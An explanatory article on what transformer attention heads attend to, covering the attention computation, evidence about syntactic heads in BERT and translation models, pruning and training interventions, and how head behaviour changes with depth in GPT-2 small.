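# What attention heads attend to: words, grammatical relations and abstract concepts across the layers of a transformer

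## How an attention head works and why it came to be described as linking words

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Its characteristic operation is attention, which moves information from one place in a text to another. Small units called attention heads do this, and a large model has thousands of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

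Introductory lessons usually describe an attention head as linking related words, such as a verb and its object or a pronoun and its noun. This description grew out of work on machine translation between 2014 and 2017. Researchers have since tested it on models ranging from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some heads fit this description closely. Others match on meaning, on a role in a pattern, or on whether an answer is correct, and the linked words explain rather little about what those heads do.

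### Tokens, positions and hidden states

Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. Small details affect how a word is split. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise.

A token's place in the input is its position. The model first assigns each position a vector (a list of numbers) that depends only on the token and its position. The word "match" at a given position therefore starts with the same vector whether the text is about tennis or candles.

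A stack of layers then revises the vectors. A typical layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only the heads can move information between positions. Each component adds its output to the vector at a position instead of replacing it, and Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a hidden state deep in the network can hold information about the original token along with much information from other positions.

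### One head, step by step

A head updates one position, the destination, with information from a set of source positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) sets out the calculation. The hidden state at destination $i$ is $x_i$, and the hidden state at source $j$ is $x_j$. The head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are learned in training.

1. Multiplying the destination's hidden state by $W_Q$ gives a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
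2. Multiplying each source's hidden state by $W_K$ gives a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
3. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$, gives a score: $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
5. Multiplying each source's hidden state by $W_V$ gives a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head adds the values up in proportion to their weights.
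6. Multiplying that sum by $W_O$ gives the head's output, which goes into the residual stream at the destination.

For all positions at once, steps 3 to 5 fit on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, the value in the 2017 model, undivided scores would typically be around 8 in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the training signal through softmax almost vanish. Models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-3, also set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

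Suppose that in the three-token text "the cat slept", the destination is "slept" and the scores are 2 for "cat", 0 for "the" and 0 for "slept" itself. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the total is 9.39, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). Adding 5 to all three scores would change nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the text had 100 tokens and the other 99 all scored 0, the same score of 2 would give "cat" a weight of only 0.07. A weight therefore measures how a source's score compares with the others, and the weights sum to 1 even when no source is a good match.

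### What a head compares and what it moves

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This is a bilinear function of the two hidden states, meaning that the score is linear in either one when the other is fixed. A toy case shows where the 2 in the example could come from. Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers, the first marking nouns and the second marking verbs, so that "cat" is (1, 0), "slept" is (0, 1) and "the" is (0, 0). Suppose also that the matrix between the two hidden states, scaling included, has a 2 in the entry that pairs a verb at the destination with a noun at the source, and zeros elsewhere. The score from "slept" to "cat" is then 2, and the scores from "slept" to "the" and to itself are 0.

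This arithmetic is the same whether or not the numbers represent parts of speech. If the first number marked positions that hold a correct answer, and the second marked positions where the model must output one, the same matrix would produce the same weights. A head's matches depend on what the hidden states contain and which parts of them its matrices pick out.

Elhage and colleagues split the head into two parts. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, or QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, or OV circuit, determines what the head writes from there, so the output at the destination is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The two circuits can use unrelated information about the same token. For example, a head might select a token by its grammatical role and copy its meaning.

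The split causes errors in the very small models that Elhage and colleagues examined, which have one layer of attention and no feed-forward networks. Suppose a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit compares "keep" with "in" or "at", and its OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit covers all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often.

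In that one-layer setting, a head compares something close to the tokens themselves. From the second layer on, the hidden states also contain the output of heads in earlier layers, so a head can choose which position to attend to using information that came from a third position. Induction heads depend on this. They find an earlier match for the current context and copy what followed it. Elhage and colleagues saw them develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

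### From word alignment to pictures of grammar

Older statistical translation systems relied on word alignment, a record of which source word each translated word corresponds to. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) brought the idea into a neural network. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. The new system kept a vector for every source word and took a weighted average of those vectors for each French word it produced. It computed the scores with a small neural network, whereas transformers use a dot product, but it already used the softmax and the weighted sum. On English-to-French translation, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50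 words.

Bahdanau and colleagues defined the weight as the probability that a target word "is aligned to, or translated from" a given source word. They also described it as reflecting the importance of that source word's vector. Their plots made it natural to read the weights as alignments. When the system translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the large weights run backwards through the English phrase, as they would in an alignment drawn by a human. Another plot already showed more than alignment. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", the system gave weight to both "the" and "man" while producing "l'", since the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows.

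Two 2017 papers measured how well attention weights matched word alignments in recurrent networks, the design that preceded the transformer. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) checked how often the most heavily weighted source word was the one that a standard alignment program picked. The two agreed in 72.5% to 78.0% of cases for five language directions, but in only 14.9% for German to English, because the weights were one position away from the expected word, although the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles had no explanation for the shift. They noted that each source vector in these systems carries information from the entire sentence, so a neighbouring vector may well have held what the system needed.

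Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention with hand-made word alignments for each part of speech in German-to-English translation. Attention followed alignment most closely for nouns. The mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs, yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb requires information from other parts of the sentence, and that the spread-out attention supplies it. So even in translation, where the word-linking account began, attention that departed from word alignment was often useful.

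The transformer's heads mostly connect positions within a single sentence, so their weights can't be read as an alignment between a sentence and its translation. Vaswani and colleagues offered another reading in an appendix of pictures. In one picture, several heads connect the verb "making" to the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult". In another, two heads give sharply focused weights from the word "its", and according to the caption they are apparently involved in working out what the pronoun refers to. Vaswani and colleagues are cautious throughout, writing that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. They give examples but don't count how many heads behave this way or how often.

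Google's announcement, the blog post *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), was less cautious. Uszkoreit, one of the system's designers, wrote that the word "bank" can attend directly to "river" to get the right meaning. He also showed two sentences with different endings, where "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other, and the attention weights shift to match. The weights shown came from one of eight heads, between the fifth and sixth layers of an English-to-French model.

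Alammar (2018), in *The Illustrated Transformer*, built an introduction around that example, "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", and courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other universities have used the introduction. *The Illustrated Transformer* also shows a second head that attends from "it" to "tired", and says that a picture of all the heads together is harder to interpret. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, the text version of a lesson from a YouTube channel with millions of subscribers, use the example of adjectives updating their nouns, with "fluffy" and "blue" modifying "creature". They state that the example is made up and that the behaviour of real heads is much harder to parse, a caveat that is easy to lose when people repeat the example.

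### Four claims inside the word-linking account

The account combines several claims that can be true or false independently. For instance, a head could track grammatical relations perfectly without affecting the model's predictions.

1. A position stands for its word. A line from "it" to "animal" suggests that the head collects information about the word "animal". The formula refers only to the hidden state at that position. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often sets aside part of its space for information about other tokens.

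2. A large weight marks an important link. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight gives how much a word counts in computing the next representation. As a description of one multiplication this is right. The effect also depends on the size of what the weight multiplies, however. If the OV circuit turned "cat" into a vector of length 10 and "the" into one of length 100, the weight of 0.79 would contribute about 8 and the weight of 0.11 about 11.

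3. The links are grammatical relations. This is the narrower syntactic-role account, and its best support comes from BERT, where Clark and colleagues found heads that follow particular relations such as verb to object. Plenty of useful links have nothing to do with grammar. Sanderson and Sun mention that "wizard" anywhere in a passage makes it likelier that "Harry" is Harry Potter.

4. Links become more conceptual with depth. On this view early layers handle words and syntax, and later ones handle things like tone or topic. Sanderson and Sun put it as a hope about what repeated layers make possible. The pictures of 2017 are awkward evidence for it, since the links from "making" and "its" both come from layer 5 of 6, where the claim would predict something more abstract than verb phrases and pronouns.

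### Tools for testing the claims

A plot of attention weights does not show what information the head moved or whether the rest of the network used it, so researchers combine such plots with experiments on the model's internal vectors.

In ablation, researchers remove a head's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average output over many texts, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. A large decline in accuracy is evidence that the model relied on the head, but a small one is harder to interpret because another head may supply the same information.

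In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in a chosen respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter then copies an internal vector from the France run into the Italy run and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the vector carried information that affects the answer.

A feature is a direction in a hidden state that represents one property, such as the text being in French or a word naming an aunt. How far a hidden state extends along that direction indicates how strongly the property is present. One hidden state can contain many features at once, so a position may hold information about much more than its own word.

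A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. People or other models then label each feature by examining the texts in which it is active, so the labels are interpretations. When both hidden states in the bilinear score are written as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of a destination feature and a source feature, plus terms for the reconstruction error.

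## Heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations

The best support for the syntactic-role account comes from BERT. Google trained it on 3.3 billion tokens of English, mainly by hiding some words and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. The training data had no labels for subjects or objects. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and Clark and colleagues compared all 144 heads with the grammatical links that linguists draw between words.

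A dependency relation connects a word to its parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "the cat chased a mouse", "mouse" is the direct object of its parent "chased", and "the" is the determiner of its parent "cat". Every word has exactly one parent, except the main word of the sentence (here "chased"), which has none.

### Treating each head as a parser

Clark and colleagues used each head as a parser without any further training. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. BERT splits some words into pieces (about 8% of them in the test text), so the researchers added up the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They tested the heads on Wall Street Journal articles annotated for grammar and scored attention in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent.

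Many grammatical relations can be guessed from word order alone. An English determiner often comes right before its noun, so a rule that always picks the next word finds the noun 51.7% of the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best rule of this kind, such as "one word to the right" or "two words to the left". The table gives the best head for selected relations. Each arrow in the second column runs from the attending word to the word it attends to, and 8-11 in the third column means head 11 in layer 8.

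| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best position rule (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | the → cat | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | mouse → chased | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → eaten | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | her → book | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | in → garden | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
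| Noun compound | tennis → match | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | cat → chased | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Clause as complement | left → said | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Position can't explain the determiner and direct-object heads. The best positional rule finds the verb for 40.0% of objects, while head 8-10 finds it for 86.8%. The noun-compound head beats its rule by only 0.2 points. Since that is the best result among 144 heads, each tried in two directions, it is no evidence that the head does more than attend to the next word. The 99.1% for verb particles is also a modest gain, because the rule already gets 91.4%. The result for subjects is surprisingly weak given how central they are to a sentence.

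No single head comes close to parsing a sentence. Across all relations, the best head finds the right parent for 34.5% of words, about 8 percentage points more than a rule that always picks the next word. Clark and colleagues write that they would not say individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

For every relation in the table except the object of a preposition, the better direction runs from the dependent to its parent. For example, the object attends to the verb, whereas popular explanations tend to have the verb attending to its object. Clark and colleagues think this is probably because a dependent has only one parent, while a parent can have several dependents.

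Two details of the scoring make the results look slightly cleaner than they are. In phrases like "the company's profits", head 7-6 attends most to the "'s" where the annotation has "company", and Clark and colleagues counted this as correct. They also excluded the separator markers that BERT places between passages. These markers receive much of the attention in these layers, so the word scored as most attended may have a small weight.

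### Combining the heads, and a head for coreference

If different heads specialise in different relations, then the 144 together should contain more grammar than any one of them. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, that reads only the attention weights. The probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

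where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. The numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ set how much the probe trusts each head in each direction, and they are all that it learns. This probe found the right parent for 61% of words.

A second version of the probe also receives GloVe vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words independently of context. This lets it weight heads differently for different word pairs, for example by relying mostly on head 8-11 when the pair is "the" and "cat". Its accuracy was 77%. The same probe scored 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights, so the grammar comes from training rather than the architecture. Some of the 77% comes from the words themselves, since a small network given GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, reached 58%. The 19-point gap is a rough estimate of what attention adds.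 Because the probe was trained on annotated parses, its accuracy shows that grammatical information can be recovered from the attention weights, but BERT's later layers may not combine the heads in this way.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she". Given a later mention, head 5-4 attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention is correct 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word is correct 52% of the time. A rule-based system that checks for matching words, then for matching number, gender and person, scored 69%. Head 5-4 came closest to that system on ordinary noun phrases (58% against 60%), and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can loosely match synonyms. Coreference is a relation of meaning and can cross sentence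 boundaries, which dependency relations can't, so this head fits the word-linking account well but not the syntactic-role account.

### Where these heads sit

Every head in the table is between layer 4 and layer 9 of 12. The determiner and direct-object heads are both in layer 8, and the coreference head is in layer 5. If attention moved from syntax to meaning with depth, the coreference head would be expected to come after the other two. Heads that attend mainly to a neighbouring word are more common in the first layers. The five heads that give more than half their attention to the next token are in layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6. Attention in BERT-base therefore shifts somewhat from position to grammar with depth, but these results show no shift from grammar to meaning. They cover only the best head for each relation in a single model.

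A different measurement gives the progression more support. Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, trained classifiers on the output vectors of individual heads in seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and ELECTRA. The heads that accurately predicted sentence length and parse tree depth were mostly in lower layers, while those that accurately predicted whether the subject is plural were in the middle layers. Heads in the upper layers did best at detecting sentences with two adjacent words swapped or a noun or verb replaced.

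Jo and Myaeng describe the last two tasks as more semantic, although noticing swapped words could just as well count as syntax. ELECTRA-large was an exception, with most of its best heads in lower layers. Jo and Myaeng's classifiers took as input each head's output at one position that stands for the whole sentence. They therefore measured the information in that output, which earlier layers may already have added to the hidden states. Clark and colleagues measured which words a head connects, and the two measures can easily peak in different layers.

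### Specialists, but no parser

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, using a different set of annotated sentences. RoBERTa-large is a version of BERT trained longer on more data. Each model has 24 layers of 16 heads.

Their first method again linked each word to the one it attended to most, this time ignoring the direction of the link. The best heads in BERT-large found 86.4% of direct objects, against 40.5% for a rule based on word position, and 60.7% of subjects, against 40.4%. For adjectives and adverbs, the advantage was only about 5 percentage points. RoBERTa-large is better than BERT-large at many language tasks, but it did worse on almost every relation, finding 69.3% of direct objects, so better performance on language tasks evidently doesn't require heads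 that follow grammatical relations more closely.

The second method tested whether one head could produce a whole parse. It treats the attention weights as the strengths of possible links and finds the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the largest total weight that connects all the words without forming a loop. The resulting trees were usually only a little better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, even though Htut and colleagues gave the method, but not the baseline, the correct main word to start from. Htut and colleagues concluded that some heads in the models specialise in particular relations, but that no single head captures the whole parse.

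They also checked whether fine-tuning (further training on a task) changes the results. Fine-tuning on judgements of grammatical acceptability barely changed the scores. Fine-tuning on inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, raised the score for clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every reported score for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the test set may have had only 27 cases, in which case the gain is four extra correct answers.

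Constituency grammar describes a sentence as nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase, rather than as dependency relations between words. In *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, Luo (2021) looked for these phrases in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base by comparing how adjacent words spread their attention and placing a phrase boundary where two neighbours attend very differently.

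The best BERT head scored 39.47 out of 100 on whole trees, on a measure that penalises both missed and false phrases. A baseline that always branches to the right scored 39.46. The method includes a bias towards right-branching trees, which suit English, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the head learned anything about phrase structure. The best BERT heads recovered 46% of noun phrases against 25% for the baseline, and 65% of adverb phrases against 38%, but they did slightly worse than the baseline on verb phrases. On average, the best trees came from the upper layers in BERT and the middle layers in RoBERTa, so the depth at which phrase structure appears depends on the model, even with the same measure and architecture.

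### Whether the model uses these heads

All of this evidence is correlational. Clark and colleagues accept that limit because they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and they considered a head that tracks a relation an important finding even if the model does not always use it.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested how useful attention heads are in translation models. The encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 6 layers of 8 heads. They called a head syntactic if it beat the best rule based only on word position by at least 10% on one of four grammatical relations. In a model that translates film subtitles into Russian, the best head found the verb for 84% of objects, compared with 46% for the rule. They also found heads that attend to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time, and one head in the first layer that attends to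 the rarest words in the sentence.

They then pruned the heads. The method multiplies the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ and continues training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} P(g_h \neq 0)$$

Training keeps a head only if it improves translation by more than the penalty on its gate, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. On English-to-Russian news and web text, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and on subtitles, a model with 4 heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

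This is good evidence that tracking syntax helps a translation model, but the adjacent-word heads and the rare-word head also survived pruning, so syntax was not uniquely useful. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. This makes it hard to say what a given head did in the original model, but it suggests that the relations were valuable, because training moved them into the heads that remained.

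Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large share of the heads in translation models and BERT at test time without a significant loss in performance. Some layers still worked with only one head. Given this redundancy, if removing one syntactic head has little effect, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the relation.

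Luo's removal tests also had different results in different models. He ranked the heads in each layer by how well they recovered phrases, then disabled some of them in models that judge whether two questions mean the same. In BERT, disabling the worst seven heads per layer left accuracy above 80%, more than 10 points higher than disabling the best seven. In RoBERTa, disabling the worst heads lowered accuracy more than disabling the best, for up to six heads per layer. Phrase structure in a head's attention is therefore not a reliable sign that the head matters to the model's accuracy.

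### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Tests on a finished model can't show whether it needed syntactic heads to learn grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base models from scratch and tracked their syntactic heads and grammatical ability during training. They scored the heads much as Clark and colleagues had, and measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The BLiMP score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gets 0.50.

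Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, in a short window of training, and the BLiMP score jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the first caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum runs over pairs of words with a dependency relation, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest weight any head gives from $i$ to $j$ plus the largest from $j$ to $i$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages of three runs after 100,000 training steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

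| Syntactic attention in training | Loss on hidden words (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention made BERT worse at grammar, which is the best causal evidence for the syntactic-role account in BERT. But the suppressed models still scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the normal ones, which supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' view that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP scores and made the model much worse at its main task, so a more grammatical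 pattern of attention isn't better in general. Brief suppression at the start of training helped slightly, though the benefit faded with longer training.

A possible confound is that grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues observed that the suppressed models no longer concentrated on the nearest words, which could explain some of the damage. They acknowledge that their intervention may act on something closely tied to syntactic attention. But when they shifted the timing of the jump in syntactic attention, the jump in BLiMP scores still followed it, which supports their interpretation.

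However, across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting point, those with more syntactic attention did no better on BLiMP. The two results can both hold if a model needs some syntactic attention to get started but gains nothing from having more. Chen and colleagues also suggest that some heads may be vestigial, meaning that they were useful early in training and remain after they are no longer needed.

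The same sequence occurs in models that read from left to right. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tracked the Pythia family, which has many published intermediate versions, and small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. Syntactic attention rose suddenly in these models, and gains on BLiMP followed. This part of their work is correlational.

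### Tests on GPT-2 and newer models

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, October 2026) tests whether what such heads attend to affects the model's predictions. It uses four heads in GPT-2 small, identified by Ryu and Lewis in 2021, that attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen gave the model 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" would be a sensible next word if the subject is the woman, and "dusty" if it is the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, in this case "window".

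They measured the result on a scale where 1 means the model chooses between the two words as it would after "The woman is", and 0 means it chooses as it would after "The window is". If these heads determined the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5. It fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

Timkey and Linzen then did the same to random sets of four other heads. On this scale, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12.3% of simulations, too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which meets that standard. The experiment covers only one small model from 2019 and one sentence pattern. Still, the result is awkward for the syntactic-role account, because the subject heads follow exactly the relation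 that the prediction depends on. Information about the subject may reach the verb by other routes, or the subject heads may be vestiges of the kind Chen and colleagues describe.

Claims about current models often rely on older studies. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes heads for specific syntactic relations as "amply shown" in large language models and translation systems. Four of the five studies it cites in support are from 2018 or 2019 and examined translation models, BERT and RoBERTa.

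Experiments on newer models have mostly tested related questions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units (single numbers inside the network) that respond most to syntax in each of seven language models, and disabled them. Average accuracy on BLiMP fell by between 0.76 and 20.91 points depending on the model, with the largest drops in Gemma and Mistral. Some models therefore concentrate grammatical information in a small share of their units, but these units are not attention heads. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) disabled heads and feed-forward networks one at a time while a model carried out syntactic transformations of sentences. The feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and the heads for 35%. Heads have to combine information from different words, but much of the grammatical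 processing seems to happen afterwards.

The most favourable recent result for the word-linking account again comes from translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) covers four models (EuroLLM at two sizes, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3) and 50 kinds of case in which the right translation depends on context. Some heads attend to the linguistically relevant word, and strengthening that attention improves the translation, which is causal evidence from models much newer than BERT. However, these are links that a translator needs from context, so the result is more relevant to heads like BERT's coreference head than to those that connect verbs with their subjects and objects.

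## How head behaviour changes with depth, measured in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a good model for testing whether attention becomes more conceptual with depth, because researchers have examined all of its 144 heads. OpenAI released the model in 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base, but it reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Researchers number its layers and heads from 0 to 11, so head 4.11 is the last head in the fifth layer.

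### The origin of "syntax first, meaning later"

The expectation that a network handles syntax first and meaning later comes in large part from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019). Older language software was a pipeline in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

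They trained probes on BERT's hidden states for eight tasks of this kind, without changing BERT itself. A probe first received layer 0 alone, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, and they recorded the gain in score $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ from adding each layer $\ell$. Averaging the layer numbers in proportion to these gains gives the task's expected layer:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

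If layer 2 raised the score by 20 points, layer 8 raised it by 10, and no other layer helped, the expected layer would be (2 × 20 + 8 × 10) / 30 = 4.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference. But for many tasks, most of the gains came in the first seven layers, and information for the semantic tasks was generally spread across the whole network. The order could also change within a sentence. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and switched to an organisation (the sports team) only after they had labelled it as the thing being smoked.

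Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the experimental findings but rejected the conclusion that BERT works as a pipeline. They pointed out that tasks differ in context length, the number of tokens a probe must span to answer. In BERT-base, dependency relations had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of context lengths. But the order reversed if the test set contained only long dependencies (9 tokens or more) and short names (3 to 5 tokens). By varying the mix of lengths, they could get 196 different rankings of seven tasks, so any one ranking depends heavily on the examples in the test set. The kind of task still matters, because 196 is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, also re-examined the probing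 evidence and found no conclusive support for separate stages.

A probe's success at layer 10 may also depend on information that earlier layers added, so researchers have to measure the heads themselves to find out what they do at each depth.

### Attention between grammatically related words

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For each head, they calculated the share of attention that connects tokens with a dependency relation between them:

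$$\text{DepAl} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, \text{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in sentence $x$, and $\text{dep}$ is 1 if the two tokens have a dependency relation and 0 otherwise. The scores exclude attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of the total on average and seemed to be a head's default target when no other token was relevant. The scores therefore describe less than half of the model's attention.

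Vig and Belinkov report that attention aligns most strongly with grammar in the middle layers, peaking in layers 2 to 4 (the third to fifth of twelve). Attention also covers the shortest distances in these layers, and in English, tokens close together are much more likely to have a grammatical relation. The probability was 0.42 for adjacent tokens, 0.07 for tokens five apart and 0.02 for tokens ten apart.

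A head can therefore get a high score without any sensitivity to grammar. A head that gave half its attention to the previous token and half to the token five back, whatever the words were, would score about 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.245. The head with the highest alignment in the model, 4.11, is almost exactly such a case. It attends to the previous token, and its pattern varies less with the text than any other head's. Its score of 0.42 is what a rule of always picking the previous token would get.

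Across all heads, the correlation between attention distance and alignment was −0.73, so a linear relationship with distance accounts for about half of the variation. As a baseline, Vig and Belinkov plotted the share of all token pairs that have a dependency relation, regardless of distance. This is a weaker comparison than the positional rules Clark and colleagues used for BERT. The peak in layers 2 to 4 is good evidence that those layers attend to nearby tokens, but much weaker evidence that they specialise in syntax.

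Alignment is low in the first layers partly because many heads there attend by position in ways that miss grammatical links. One head in layer 0 attends mainly to the current token, which can't have a relation with itself, and its alignment score is 0.04. Vig and Belinkov suggest that alignment declines in deeper layers because heads there attend to very specific constructions and to tokens further back than most dependency relations reach. Those relations span 3.89 tokens on average.

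### What heads attend to at each depth, and how far away

The clearest change with depth was in which parts of speech the heads attended to. The five heads that gave the largest share of their attention to determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, and the top five for proper nouns were all in the last three. Deeper layers also gave more attention to subjects, while lower layers gave more to auxiliaries, conjunctions and negations. Individual heads could be quite specialised. Head 9.0 gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21%. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the average share of attention.

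Vig and Belinkov consider this consistent with deeper layers focusing on higher-level properties. The progression is modest, though, since a proper noun is not obviously more abstract than a determiner.

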